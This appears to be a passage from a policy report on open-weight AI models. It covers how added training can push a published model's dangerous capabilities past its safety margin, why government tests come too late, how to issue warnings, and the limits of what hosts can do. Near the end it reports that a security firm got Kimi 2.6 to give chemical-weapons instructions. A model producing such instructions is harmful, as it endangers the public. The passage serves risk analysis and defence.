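An outside team with comparable resources could have tried similar training on the public GLM-5.2, though it might well have gained less without Z.ai's training tasks and experience. Still, anyone who had based GLM-5.2's margin on the small gains OpenAI found from cyber training gpt-oss would have had to revise it in August. Testing GLM-5.2 only with new scaffolds would have missed most of the gain from training.

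Government institutes also test published models, but their results come too late to affect the release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after the weights were released. For GLM-5.3, CAISI's assessment came out in mid-September and the Japanese one on October 30, about two months after the model's publication. Such tests can still prompt a warning or inform the next release.

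### Who can act on a warning

In a useful warning, the developer names the ability, states how certain the finding is and tells defenders what to do first, without explaining how to bring the ability out. The developer may want to warn governments and the makers of affected software privately before warning the public, because misusers can also learn from a public warning which model to download.

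Sites that host models can remove the original and its stripped versions, or require users to identify themselves. Tse and colleagues consider these sites the natural place for such controls once the developer has lost its own. Companies that run the model for customers can also stop doing so, which matters when the model is too large for most people's hardware. Existing methods for inferring which base model a renamed version came from could help hosts find copies, though a determined person can defeat these methods.

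Removing a model from a hosting site doesn't delete the copies people already have. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Many were probably automated or repeated, but if even a small fraction produced separate copies, there would be far too many to trace.

The most durable response is to strengthen barriers outside the model, by installing software fixes faster, watching networks for automated attacks and screening DNA orders. This raises the threshold, because someone would need a more capable model to do the same harm. In the invented example, if better defences raised the threshold from 75 to 79, that would offset two years of gains from scaffolds. The developer can pay for some of this work, but it mostly depends on other companies and on governments.

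No one can recall published weights, see how people use private copies or force anyone to install a safer version. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model later proves to be in the red zone, the response has to shift from the developer to everyone around the model. Reporting a problem to the developer may therefore achieve little. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for making chemical weapons and alerted Moonshot, but had heard nothing back when CBS News published its report. If Moonshot had replied promptly, it might have fixed its own service and later models, but it could not have changed the copies on other people's machines.
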